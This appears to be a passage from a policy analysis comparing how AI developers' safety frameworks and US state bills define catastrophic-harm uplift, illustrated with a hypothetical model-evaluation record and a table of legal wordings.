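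GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic recommends a standard for the whole industry, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but does not commit to meeting it on its own. This is a test of uplift, and a demanding one, because the developer has to make the argument. It has also become harder to meet. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy* reports that the company acknowledges growing uncertainty in measuring capability thresholds, particularly in biology.

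Google DeepMind and Meta also set different tests in their 2025 policies. Google DeepMind again looked at uplift, in this case whether a model could substantially increase a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Meta reserved its top level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This is stricter than a but-for test, because it excludes any scenario that a rival's model would enable just as well.

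Some policies also make a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. GovAI notes that under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to keep certain protections against chemical and biological misuse, including filters on the model's answers and access controls, whatever its competitors did.

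A clause about rivals in a company's framework could weaken the company's duties under SB 53. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large developer that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if the framework already allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release, the developer could adopt them without modifying the framework. The attorney general could still enforce the framework, but it would no longer require the original safeguards.

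### One test record under six wordings

Suppose a developer has finished testing a new model and has to decide whether to release it. It used harmless stand-ins for the chemistry of nerve agents, and its record contains three results:

- The model scored 58 percent on a troubleshooting test. Only one expert in five scored above 35 percent.
- With the safeguards on, specialists got useful help in 3 of 200 sessions. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent.
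- In a trial with the safeguards off, the developer assigned 432 novices to each of three groups. With an AI-free internet, 22 people completed the task. With a rival's model, which is already on sale, 41 did. With the new model, 43 did.

The new model raised the success rate to 10 percent, from 5.1 percent with the AI-free internet, a ratio of 1.95 (95 percent interval, 1.2 to 3.2). Compared with the rival's model, it added half a percentage point, with an interval from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 4.4.

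| Wording | What the record shows | What is missing | Who bears the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024: harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model | Novices' success roughly doubles compared with an AI-free internet | Results for experts, for fine-tuned copies, and for a control group with smaller AI models | The developer, which had to reasonably exclude a hazardous capability |
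| SB 1047, final text: "will cause or materially enable" | The model has the knowledge, and its safeguards usually hold | How many dangerous people will try, and whether a doubling on a stand-in task is "material" | Both: the developer had to test with reasonable care, and the state had to prove a violation |
| New York's A print: "substantially easier or more likely", with rivals' models in the baseline | Little or no gain over the rival's model | A trial large enough to rule out a gain of a few points | The state |
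| Original RAISE Act: substantial factor, probable consequence and preventable conduct | Misuse is foreseeable, since specialists sometimes got past the safeguards | Whether an attack is "probable", and whether a better safeguard would stop it | The state, on all three conditions |
| Enacted laws: a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer will "materially contribute" | Expert-level answers and a measurable gain for novices | How large a risk has to be to count as material, and whether the same help is public | Mostly the state, because the developer may publish any assessment that is honest and reasonable |
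| SB 3444: "caused or materially enabled", as a condition of the liability shield | Support for a claim that the model could have enabled an attack | Evidence from an actual attack, such as chat records | The company, which has to bring the attack within the shield |

The choice of control group affects the result more than anything else in the record. The same 43 successes count as a doubling under the April 2024 text but as almost no increase under New York's A print. A developer that could choose its own control group would have a strong incentive to pick the one with the rival's model.

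The comparison with the AI-free internet is also close to the 50 percent threshold that courts use in civil cases. A ratio of 1.95 gives a probability of causation of 49 percent. If two more of the 432 people with the new model had finished, the probability would have been 51 percent. The statutes and bills don't specify a confidence level or a margin of error, so a judge would have to decide how much weight to give a difference of two people.
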